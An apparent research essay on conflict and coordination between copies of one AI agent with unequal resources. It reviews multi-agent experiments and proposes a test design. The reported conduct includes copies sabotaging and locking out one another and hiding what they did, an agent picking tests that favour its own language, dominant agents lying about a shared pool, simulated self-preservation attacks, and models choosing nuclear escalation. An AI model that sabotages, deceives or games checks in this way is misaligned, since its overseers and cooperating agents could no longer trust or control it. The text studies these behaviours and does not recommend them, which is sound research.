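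But those programs are ordinary code, which is much easier to read than a trained neural network. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to people looking at each other's MRI scans, and argues that this would be useful only with much better interpretability. Two copies have an advantage because each can compare its partner with a version saved on the day of the split. But if both have kept learning, a cautious copy might mistake harmless differences for drift.

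### Merging

The copies could also merge into one agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading involves bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder for companies to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to take over from both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes the merged agent as combining the originals' utility functions.

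Agents with different goals must agree on how much weight each goal gets before they can combine them. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* also objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine. Copies with the same goal avoid the first problem because they have no differing goals to weigh. They may also avoid the second, because they can give control of both sites to an untouched backup from the day of the split without writing the goal down.

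Such an offer would also test the partner. A loyal copy that agrees loses nothing it values except the useful knowledge it has gained since the split, which it could pass on. A drifted copy has a reason to refuse, because it would be handing its site to an agent with a different goal. But a drifted copy could also agree and then tamper with the backup or pass on false information. Merging also removes a safeguard, since no loyal partner will be left to stop the single agent if it later drifts. And if the radio fails, the distant site will need a local controller again, which brings back the split.

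### The same goal but different evidence

Two loyal copies can also disagree about how to achieve their goal. Suppose a new process would make 20 raider-proof panels a day if it works and none if it doesn't. It needs all the electricity from both sites, so the copies would have to stop everything else. They now make 14 panels a day, so the process is worth using if its chance of working is above 70 per cent.

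Both copies start with a 50 per cent estimate that the new process works. The factory copy then runs a trial and gets a result that is 4 times as likely if the process works as if it doesn't, which raises its estimate to 80 per cent. The arms copy runs a different trial and gets a result that is two-thirds as likely if the process works as if it doesn't, which lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. The factory copy now expects 16 panels a day from the new process, while the arms copy expects 8. If the factory copy tries to take all the electricity, the arms copy will have a reason to stop it, even if doing so means losing up to 6 panels a day.

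They need to share their evidence. If the two trials were independent, the combined odds are 4 × 2/3, or 8 to 3, a chance of about 73 per cent. Both copies should then accept the process, which has an expected output of 14.5 panels. Averaging their estimates would be a mistake, because it would give 60 per cent and lead them to reject the process.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if neither person reveals their evidence. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and a posterior is its probability for an event after seeing evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In the example, the arms copy knows that its partner started at 50 per cent,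 so it can infer from an estimate of 80 per cent how strong the evidence was.

The theorem applies to honest, rational agents who each know how the other revises its beliefs. Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement* that most criticism has focused on its assumption of a common prior. If two people have different priors, one can ask what made them different, such as their teachers or friends. They presumably had the same prior before that influence, and pursuing this far enough leads to the question of whether people inherit different priors in their genes. The two copies had identical priors when they split, so tracing their differences back ends there. But if each copy has since had further training, they may also have come to interpret the same evidence differently.

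Aaronson also showed that two agents with a common prior can agree within a margin ε, with high probability, after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each agent knows. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is on the order of 100 bits. But his method for doing the calculations with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he calls it impractical.

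Real agents rarely have perfect common knowledge, because messages can get lost. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge still limits how far apart two agents' posterior beliefs can be.

Agents can agree and still decide badly. Suppose two copies of an agent, at separate sites, each pick up one radio signal, either high or low, and raiders come if the two signals match. Each copy hears only its own signal and puts the chance of a raid at 50 per cent. They exchange these estimates and agree immediately, but neither has learned anything. If either copy had said whether its signal was high or low, the other would have known whether raiders were coming.

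In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study agents who share a reward but see different evidence. They measure a problem's difficulty by C, the smallest number of bits the agents need to exchange to make the best decision. In some problems, the agents immediately agree on an action but get a reward of only 2^(−C/2), out of a maximum of 1. When C is 10, that is about 3 per cent of the maximum. If some short exchange leads to good decisions, the paper's algorithm can quickly find another that does nearly as well. The length of this exchange doesn't depend on how many different observations the agents might make, but it may need exponentially more bits than the shortest one.

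In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes testing whether groups of its Claude models share the evidence they need to choose correctly. Each group of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent.

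In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Anthropic notes that making agents more trusting in general would help with the first problem but make this one worse. The factory and arms copies face the same difficulty. Each needs to believe a loyal partner's surprising evidence about the new process, but a drifted partner would have strong reason to fabricate such evidence.

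### Methods that get in each other's way

Two agents can also obstruct each other without disagreeing about anything. Suppose the arms copy's usual way of making drones causes power surges that ruin 3 of the factory's panels a day, so the total falls from 14 to 11. With a gentler method, the arms copy would prevent the damage but lose 1 of its own panels, giving a total of 13. It will keep using its usual method until it learns about the damage, and then switch.

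The factory copy may draw the wrong conclusion from the damage. Suppose it had put the chance of drift at 20 per cent. It thinks a drifted partner would cause such damage with a probability of 90 per cent and a loyal one with a probability of 10 per cent. After seeing the ruined panels, it should put the chance of drift at

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 per cent.

This is above its threshold of 57 per cent, so an accident leads it to disable a loyal partner.

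In Harris and Suo's maze, agents with independent goals deliberately obstructed each other with a dead-end trap. Signs of the trap appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Agents with the same reward would have no reason to set such a trap, but they could still block a corridor by accident.

Similar agents may be especially likely to get in each other's way, because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Groups of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its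 changes accepted, though no group made a good game.

If agents can't avoid obstructing each other, they can let a mediator decide which method to keep. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a mediator as a party that commits to a rule for acting and lets the players opt in. For the two copies, the rule could be as simple as trying each way of making drones for a day, counting the panels at both sites, and keeping the better one. Both copies want the highest total, so neither has a reason to cheat, provided they trust whoever does the counting.

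### Anthropic's experiments with copies of one model

In another experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaws, even though they had started with the same instructions and equipment, so methods can diverge without differences in resources.

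The group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Independent agents that did not communicate found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the main benefit of the group may have been that it looked in different places.

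Agents did much worse when they shared a limited resource and had no way to coordinate. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and the agents set up programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Each agent was mainly trying to get its own jobs done, so their goals were closer to separate than shared. But agents with a shared goal could make the same mistake if each believed its own job was the most urgent. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the system.

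The most hostile behaviour came from an Anthropic experiment with three copies of one model. Each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and at first none knew about the others. In every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. The copies didn't share a final goal, since the program could end up in only one language, but the experiment shows that copies of one model can mistake conflicting instructions for hostility. A loyal factory copy could make the same kind of mistake about its ruined panels.

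Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, in which all three agents stood down or agreed on another solution. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement. But the more capable Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so some of those truces would have come too late if a lockout had been impossible to reverse.

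Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language to use, based on which made the program run best. In one case, the agent working in Rust, a programming language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. That agent won, and the others gave up their original instructions and accepted the result. Agents that shared the goal of making the best program would have had less reason to look for a favourable test, but each might still have wanted its own language to win if it believed that language was best.

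None of these experiments varied the agents' physical resources, for example by giving some agents factories and others weapons. They are evidence about how copies of one model communicate, specialise and respond to obstruction, but not about whether unequal equipment makes conflict more likely.

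## Experiments that gave similar agents unequal resources

Anthropic's agents all had the same equipment. Other researchers have taken agents that share a learning method or a language model and given them unequal skills, powers or weapons, or compared them in rich and poor surroundings. Most of these experiments rewarded each agent for its own results, so they are better evidence about whether methods diverge than about whether agents with a shared goal would fight.

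### Apples and houses

The earliest of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error and strengthens the actions that lead to reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives 1 point to the agent that picks it and grows back after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

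Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit by a rival's beam. Over 40 million steps of training, the agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. The learning method, the scoring and the beam were the same in every version, so the difference in firing came from the two settings that varied.

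Both players in a game of Gathering faced the same shortage, so the experiment compares poor worlds with rich ones, not a poor agent with a rich one in the same world. Each agent was also rewarded only for the apples it gathered itself. If both had been rewarded for the total number of apples, shooting each other would have lowered their score whenever two pickers could gather more than one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses Gathering as a test in work with language models, notes that attacks waste time and reduce total welfare.

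Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 paper, ties the players' rewards together. Two wolves hunt the same prey, and both get a reward if both are close when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for a joint catch was larger, or when a wolf could be further away and still earn it. In both games, each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. So the violence in Gathering did not come from the kind of fear that could make two loyal copies fight.

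*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng and colleagues, gave agents unequal skill. The agents move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses. They all have the same form of utility function, but some earn more income from each house they build. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the paper, calls this difference "build-skill". According to the summary in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), agents with low build-skill became gatherers and sold what they collected, while agents with high build-skill learned that it was more profitable to buy materials and build.

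For example, suppose the materials for one house sell for 12 coins, and a finished house earns one agent 10 coins and another 22. The first agent does better to sell the materials than to build with them. The second can buy them, build, and make a profit of 10 coins. The agents can specialise without instructions or a shared goal, because the second pays the first for the materials.

Zheng and colleagues built this world to study taxes, and it has no weapons. The closest an agent can come to a hostile act is building a house in another's way, since agents can't walk through one another's houses. The experiment is good evidence that unequal skill makes methods diverge, but it didn't test whether a skilled builder would rob a gatherer if it could.

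### Power over a common pool

With language models, researchers can put the same model in unequal positions. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, did this with eleven models. In each game, four agents running on one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. They take money out, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good. The prompt gives each agent its own payoff for the round:

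payoff = (own extraction)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

In the basic game, all four agents act at once and can take up to $30 each. Ten of the eleven models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The other three games give one agent more power. The last column shows the average drop across models, compared with the basic game, in the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

| Dominant agent | Powers | Fall in survival rate |
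|---|---|---|
| Boss | Acts last, after seeing what the others took, but can take no more than $30 | 34.5% |
| King | Acts last and can take everything that is left | 72.7% |
| King who can lie | As the king, and also tells the others how large the pool is | 87.3% |

The last step is less certain than the table suggests. In a statistical test on six of the models, letting the king lie did not make the pool collapse significantly sooner, though it did increase the king's share. Kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and most models understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less.

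A dominant agent could behave very differently from the rest without doing any damage. When GPT-5 played all four parts in the boss game, the boss took about $30 a round and each worker took about $9. Their combined take of about $57 a round was just under the $60 the pool could replace, and the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. The group earned slightly more than in the basic game.

Other models did far worse, and their kings also lost out. Suppose the three subordinates take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes all of it, he earns 28 once and the pool is gone. If he takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and he earns 23 in every round, or 276 over the game, as long as the others don't change what they take. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took about 96 per cent of what was left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately.

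Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. Borah separately asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum immediately and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, and they answered correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time. An agent that understands the sustainable plan but doesn't follow it could ruin its partner without gaining anything itself.

GPT-4o's king followed such a plan for most of the game. It took about $15 a round until round 11, then took about $75 in round 12 and explained that it no longer had to consider sustainability. The argument about the last day of a contest predicts this ending, but it also predicts that cooperation will fail in every earlier round, back to the first, which did not happen.

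How much an agent takes depends on its goal as well as its power. A dollar taken from the pool gives the taker a third of a dollar and costs each of the four agents a quarter. The taker therefore makes a net gain of a twelfth of a dollar that round, while the group loses two-thirds. Four agents that wanted the highest total would take nothing, even if one of them were a king with the right to take everything, and would earn 1,440 between them over the 12 rounds.

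Borah also had two people read 360 samples of the models' written reasoning and label each as prosocial (concerned with the group) or individualistic. The same model was usually less prosocial when it was dominant. GPT-5's reasoning was prosocial in 90 per cent of samples when it was a worker and 80 per cent when it was a boss. In the game where the king could lie, the figures were 31 per cent for the subordinates and zero for the king.

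Two OpenAI models were exceptions in some settings. o3 was more prosocial as a boss than as a worker (83 against 68 per cent), and more prosocial as an ordinary king than as a subordinate (78 against 62 per cent). GPT-4o was slightly more prosocial as an ordinary king than as a subordinate (90 against 87 per cent). When the king could lie, both models followed the usual pattern of being less prosocial in the more powerful role, with GPT-4o falling to 50 per cent as king and o3 to 14 per cent. Each figure comes from only about ten samples, so GPT-4o's 3-point gap is not meaningful.

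The words "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to act out a familiar story. Borah tested this on two models by replacing the words with neutral labels such as "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. The limit on what the dominant agent could take mattered much more. Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king, although both games used the same payoff formula.

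### When one agent has more to gain

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied how much each agent could earn from the same activity. In one of their games, agents choose how much to produce, and each unit becomes less profitable as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. An agent that produces x units earns

x × (b − total output),

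where b measures how valuable its production is.

The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro. In a game where both had a b of 15, they started at the Nash equilibrium, each producing 5 units for a payoff of 25. By the fifth round, both had cut production to 3.75 units and raised their payoffs to 28.1. The agents still behaved alike when Yao and colleagues made the values of b slightly unequal, but when the gap was large, each essentially did what was best for itself. The change was sudden, but the paper does not report how large a gap triggered it.

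The cost of behaving alike helps to explain the switch. If an agent's rival produces y units, the agent gives up

((b − 3y)/2)²

by matching the rival instead of choosing its own best output. Against a rival that produces 3.75 units, matching costs 3.5 if b is 15, 19.1 if b is 20, and 47.3 if b is 25. The cost rises steeply but smoothly. Yao and colleagues suggest that an agent accepts it up to some threshold and then gives up on matching altogether. They worked this out partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what actually drove the choices.

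Two agents with a shared goal but different values of b would not match each other's output, so a failure to match does not show that inequality destroyed cooperation. Suppose one has a b of 15 and the other 14. If each produces 3.75 units, they earn 52.5 between them. If the first produces 7.5 and the second nothing, they earn 56.25, the highest possible total. So even with a small difference, the agent with the higher b should produce everything. The factory and arms copies make 500 more panels by doing different work, so the equal treatment that Yao and colleagues attribute to a sense of fairness would be a mistake for them.

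When the agents didn't know a rival's value of b, they assumed it matched their own. Copies of one system might easily make the same assumption, which would be wrong if their resources differed.

The prompts also had a large effect. An agent told to maximise only its current round's profit settled at the Nash equilibrium. To encourage cooperation, Yao and colleagues used prompts such as one that explained that everyone would gain from lower bids and advised the agent to punish exploitation. Selfishness also does fairly little harm in this game, because an agent can reduce its rival's profit by producing more but can't seize or destroy anything.

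### Scarcity without a stated goal

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents that compete for food on a grid. The agents ran on eight different language models. An agent used energy to move and died when it ran out. It could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The basic prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

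Agents reproduced and shared energy where it was plentiful, but abundance affected models differently. In a world with two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. An attacker could gain at most another 20 units, enough to stand still for 20 more steps.

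Masumori and Ikegami interpret these attacks as a sign of a survival instinct and link aggression to larger models. The evidence for both claims is weak. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are not small models, and neither attacked. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. So some of the attacks may result from the models treating the scenario as a particular kind of story.

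Some models also put a task ahead of survival. In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial, while four other models complied in a third of them.

Both agents in the scarcity test had equally few resources, and without a stated goal we can't tell whether they wanted the same thing. A shared goal could have led to a similar result. Suppose both agents wanted at least one of them to last as long as possible. If both stand still, they use up their combined 40 units of energy in 20 steps, but one agent alone could make that energy last 40 steps. One agent should therefore give its energy to the other, and an observer who saw only the survivor could not tell whether the other agent had given up its energy or been killed for it.

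### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence about agents with different weapons. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, which Payne loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

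| | State Alpha | State Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 16 | 140 |
| Nuclear warheads | 1,944 | 347 |
| Accuracy of weapons | High | Moderate |
| Ability to survive an attack | High | Moderate |
| Leader's character | Cautious, deliberative | Unpredictable, dramatic |
| Leader's tolerance of risk | Moderate | High |

Each turn, the models also saw a summary of the military balance that made the nuclear gap look much smaller. In Payne's example, Alpha has 57 per cent of total nuclear power and 39 per cent of conventional power.

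Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. Both models then acted at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each action a severity score that the models could not see. The side that took the more severe action gained territory from the other, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

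These rules favoured escalation. A threat to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Territory alone decided the winner, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In the contest over panels, both copies would have been better off without drones, but the two leaders had no comparable way to both benefit.

### The games between copies

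In the three self-play games, the same model commanded both of these unequal forces.

| Model on both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Turn 4 | 7 turns | Rising power against declining power, no deadline |
| GPT-5.2 | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Test of an alliance, no deadline |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Deadline |

Neither copy of GPT-5.2 went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, so the model's entry does not mean that it used one. The game reached the 40-turn limit with Alpha slightly behind. Two copies of Claude with the same starting forces fought a short nuclear war.

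Unequal arsenals therefore don't by themselves determine how far two copies will escalate. The comparison is weak, though, because each model played itself only once and the situations differed. No game gave two copies equal arsenals, so the results can't show how the inequality affected escalation.

Payne suggests that Claude's copies escalated quickly because each found the other's threats credible, and that credibility therefore sped up conflict instead of preventing it, as it should have. But GPT-5.2's copies also rated each other highly credible and hardly escalated. Escalation must therefore also depend on what each side credibly intends to do.

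The models did cite their arsenals as reasons for their choices. By turn 5 of the Claude game, the copy playing Alpha was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It wrote, "I cannot win a purely conventional contest given my force disadvantage," and turned to nuclear weapons. On turn 7 it won the game by threatening Beta's cities while Beta's copy made a lesser nuclear threat. Beta's copy had also claimed nuclear superiority, although the starting profiles gave that advantage to Alpha.

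GPT-5.2 drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. Its Alpha copy held back because it reasoned that Beta's larger army and greater tolerance of risk would make Beta more willing to absorb losses if Alpha answered with force. In a game between different models, Gemini, playing Beta, dismissed Claude's nuclear moves as theatre to make up for a weak army, and replied with a nuclear demonstration of its own.

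### Rising and declining powers

In two of the scenarios, one state learned that it was a rising power and the other that it was in decline. Alpha was the rising power in one scenario and Beta in the other. Both positions gave leaders a reason to escalate. Leaders of rising powers argued that they had to act because the opportunity might not come again, and leaders of declining powers argued that any sign of weakness would invite challenges around the world.

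Payne found reasoning about windows of opportunity in every game of this type and takes it as support for theories about shifts in power. But the prompts had suggested this reasoning, because they told the rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order and the declining power that appearing weak would hasten its decline. The games show that models will adopt such reasons when given them. A copy that worked out for itself that its partner was growing stronger might reason differently.

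### Results by role

Payne reports only a few results by role. The model playing Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models, a margin that chance could easily produce.

The accidents are less direct evidence about method. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more severe one. This happened to Alpha on 34 turns and to Beta on 12, which Payne attributes to Alpha taking nuclear-level actions more often. Alpha may have done so because it had more warheads and fewer soldiers, but it was also the designated aggressor in every game, which could explain the difference equally well.

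The leaders' personalities make the results even harder to interpret. On the first turn of the Claude game, the copy playing Beta was already planning to exploit its "unpredictable reputation", which came from its profile and not from anything it had done. Payne answers that each model kept its own distinctive style whichever state it led. That shows that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weapons on a model's conduct from the effect of the leader it was playing.

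### Deadlines and nuclear superiority

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would last at most 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win. The table shows each model's wins against the other two.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
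| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than any other model's when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents were unprepared because it had previously shown restraint. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind, that it had no more turns in which to recover, and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a nuclear weapon and won.

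Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached it twice because accidents made lesser actions more severe. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it.

Payne concludes that willingness to use weapons mattered more than having them. GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the games without a deadline but lost every one against the other models. Deadlines changed its behaviour, and it began winning with the same capabilities. In the running case, whether the factory copy would rebuild its workshop also depended on the time left.

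Superior weapons were not enough to win the games, but the games can't show how much the weapons mattered because Payne never varied the arsenals. Some scenarios with deadlines also included warnings of an imminent first strike or of the destruction of the leader's government, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of time can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

### Concessions and accidents

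No model chose any of the eight available concessions in the tournament. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made giving way especially difficult for the models. A simpler possible explanation is that, under the scoring rules, a side that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much.

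The accidents may be more relevant to copies with a shared goal. When the software made an action more severe, only the state that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. The models were prompted to consider telling the other side, but none did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Anthropic's agents similarly mistook conflicting instructions for sabotage.

In a zero-sum contest, a leader may gain by letting a rival mistake an accident for a show of resolve. A loyal arms copy that accidentally damaged the factory would instead have good reason to say it was an accident. But the factory copy might not believe it, since a partner whose goal had drifted would offer the same excuse.

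### Limits that the experiments share

None of these experiments gave agents both unequal resources and an explicit goal of maximising one shared total. Gathering, *The AI Economist* and the games of Borah and of Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for their own results, Payne's game was zero-sum, and the basic version of Masumori and Ikegami's experiment had no goal. When agents in these experiments fight or exhaust a common resource, the goals alone might explain it.

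Agents with unequal resources also tended to differ in other ways. Borah's kings could take more than the others, but they also moved last, after seeing what everyone else had done. Payne's two states differed in their weapons, their leaders and which of them was the aggressor.

The samples are small, with five runs of each game per model in Borah's study and 21 games in Payne's. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies. In Anthropic's test with three conflicting instructions, the newest model reached a truce far more often than the older ones, so results such as GPT-5.2's 40 turns of restraint may be a poor guide to how its successors behave.

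## How to test the question on AI agents

Researchers could simulate the running case, giving the agents unequal equipment and a shared total to maximise. Two copies of one model would run the two sites under the same rules as before, except that drones could also seize the other copy's stored panels or shut down its equipment. Both copies need these hostile options in every condition, because researchers can't learn whether a copy would attack if it has no way to do so.

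### Four conditions

The design crosses two instructions with two sets of equipment. Half of the pairs receive the shared-outcome goal and half the own-results goal. Within each half, some pairs have the unequal sites of the running case. The others have two identical sites that can each make 8 panels or 6 drones a day, the average capacity of the unequal sites. Each copy learns from its prompt that its partner runs the same model under the same instruction.

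The prompt should state both goals explicitly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players pay into a pool that protects them all from a possible catastrophe. Most of the models changed their play when they were told that only their own payoff mattered. But the study did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so the change could have come from having any explicit goal.

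| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Equal and unequal equipment, shared-outcome goal | The effect of resources when the copies want the same result |
| Equal and unequal equipment, own-results goal | The effect of resources when the copies compete |
| Shared-outcome and own-results goals, same equipment | The effect of the goal |
| Communication channel open and closed | How much conflict comes from being unable to talk |
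| Copy 1 at the factory and copy 1 at the arms plant | The effect of names, prompt order and turn order |

The last comparison matters even for identical copies, because the simulation has to list one of them first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. In 11 of 12 pairings of different models, the players settled mostly or entirely on player A's favourite, whichever model was player A. That option was also listed first, so the models may have chosen it because player A preferred it or because of the order. Copy 1 should therefore run the factory in half of the episodes, and the order of the options should vary independently.

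Communication can greatly increase cooperation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five copies of a model in a game where contributions to a pool benefit everyone. Without messages, agents contributed something 59 per cent of the time on average. The figure rose to 92 per cent with public messages, but only to 70 per cent when all messages were private. If copies with the shared-outcome goal fight only when they can't exchange messages, the likely cause is poor coordination or distrust.

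Unequal equipment changes the copies' methods and also makes one copy better armed. An extra set of episodes can separate these effects. With identical sites, the pair makes about 10.7 panels a day no matter how the copies divide the drone work. The researchers can therefore tell one copy to make all 4 drones and the other to make none, and have the simulation deliver 2 to each site as soon as they are built. The copies then use different methods but are equally equipped and armed.

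### Two measures

For each activity k, let a and b be the shares of their time that the two copies spend on it. The difference in method is

D = ½ × Σ |a − b|, summed over all activities k.

D is 0 if the copies divide their time identically and 1 if they have no activity in common. When the copies in the running case work alone, the factory copy spends half its time on drones and the arms copy spends a quarter, so D = ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. When they cooperate, one copy spends no time on drones and the other spends half, so D = 0.5. In the contest between copies with own-results goals, D was only about 0.11, although those copies were fighting over every panel.

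The researchers have to fix the list of activities in advance, because D depends on how finely the list divides them. If one copy spends half its day on drones for guarding, and the other spends that half on drones for raiding but the rest of the day the same way, D is 0 when the list has one entry for drones and 0.5 when it has a separate entry for each use.

Chance also raises D, because a difference in either direction counts as positive. If copies with identical sites each chose at random whether to spend a quarter or half of the day on drones, D would average 0.125. D for the unequal pairs should therefore be compared with D for the equal pairs, not with zero.

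The measure of conflict is the share of episodes with at least one hostile act, meaning an order that, without the other copy's agreement, destroys, seizes or blocks something that copy controls. The researchers should write this definition down before the first run and apply it to the simulation's record of orders, regardless of what the copies say about them. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, did something similar in a simulated silver market where another bank asks a model to help manipulate the price. Margolin scored the model's trades separately from its words, and set out the hypotheses, sample and tests for the main experiment before running it.

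A yes-or-no measure does not show how much harm was done. Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent both when it gave half its tokens and when, with public messages, it gave all of them. The panel test should also record how many panels are lost to each hostile act.

### How many episodes

Suppose that pairs with equal equipment fight in 10 per cent of episodes and pairs with unequal equipment in 30 per cent. The number of episodes needed to detect this difference depends on two conventions, which *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains. They set a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists (the power).

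Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. With these conventions, the number of episodes per condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this gives

n = [1.96 × √0.32 + 0.842 × √0.30]² / 0.04 = 61.6,

so the test needs 62 episodes per condition, or 248 in all. A reference table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, gives a similar figure of 64.

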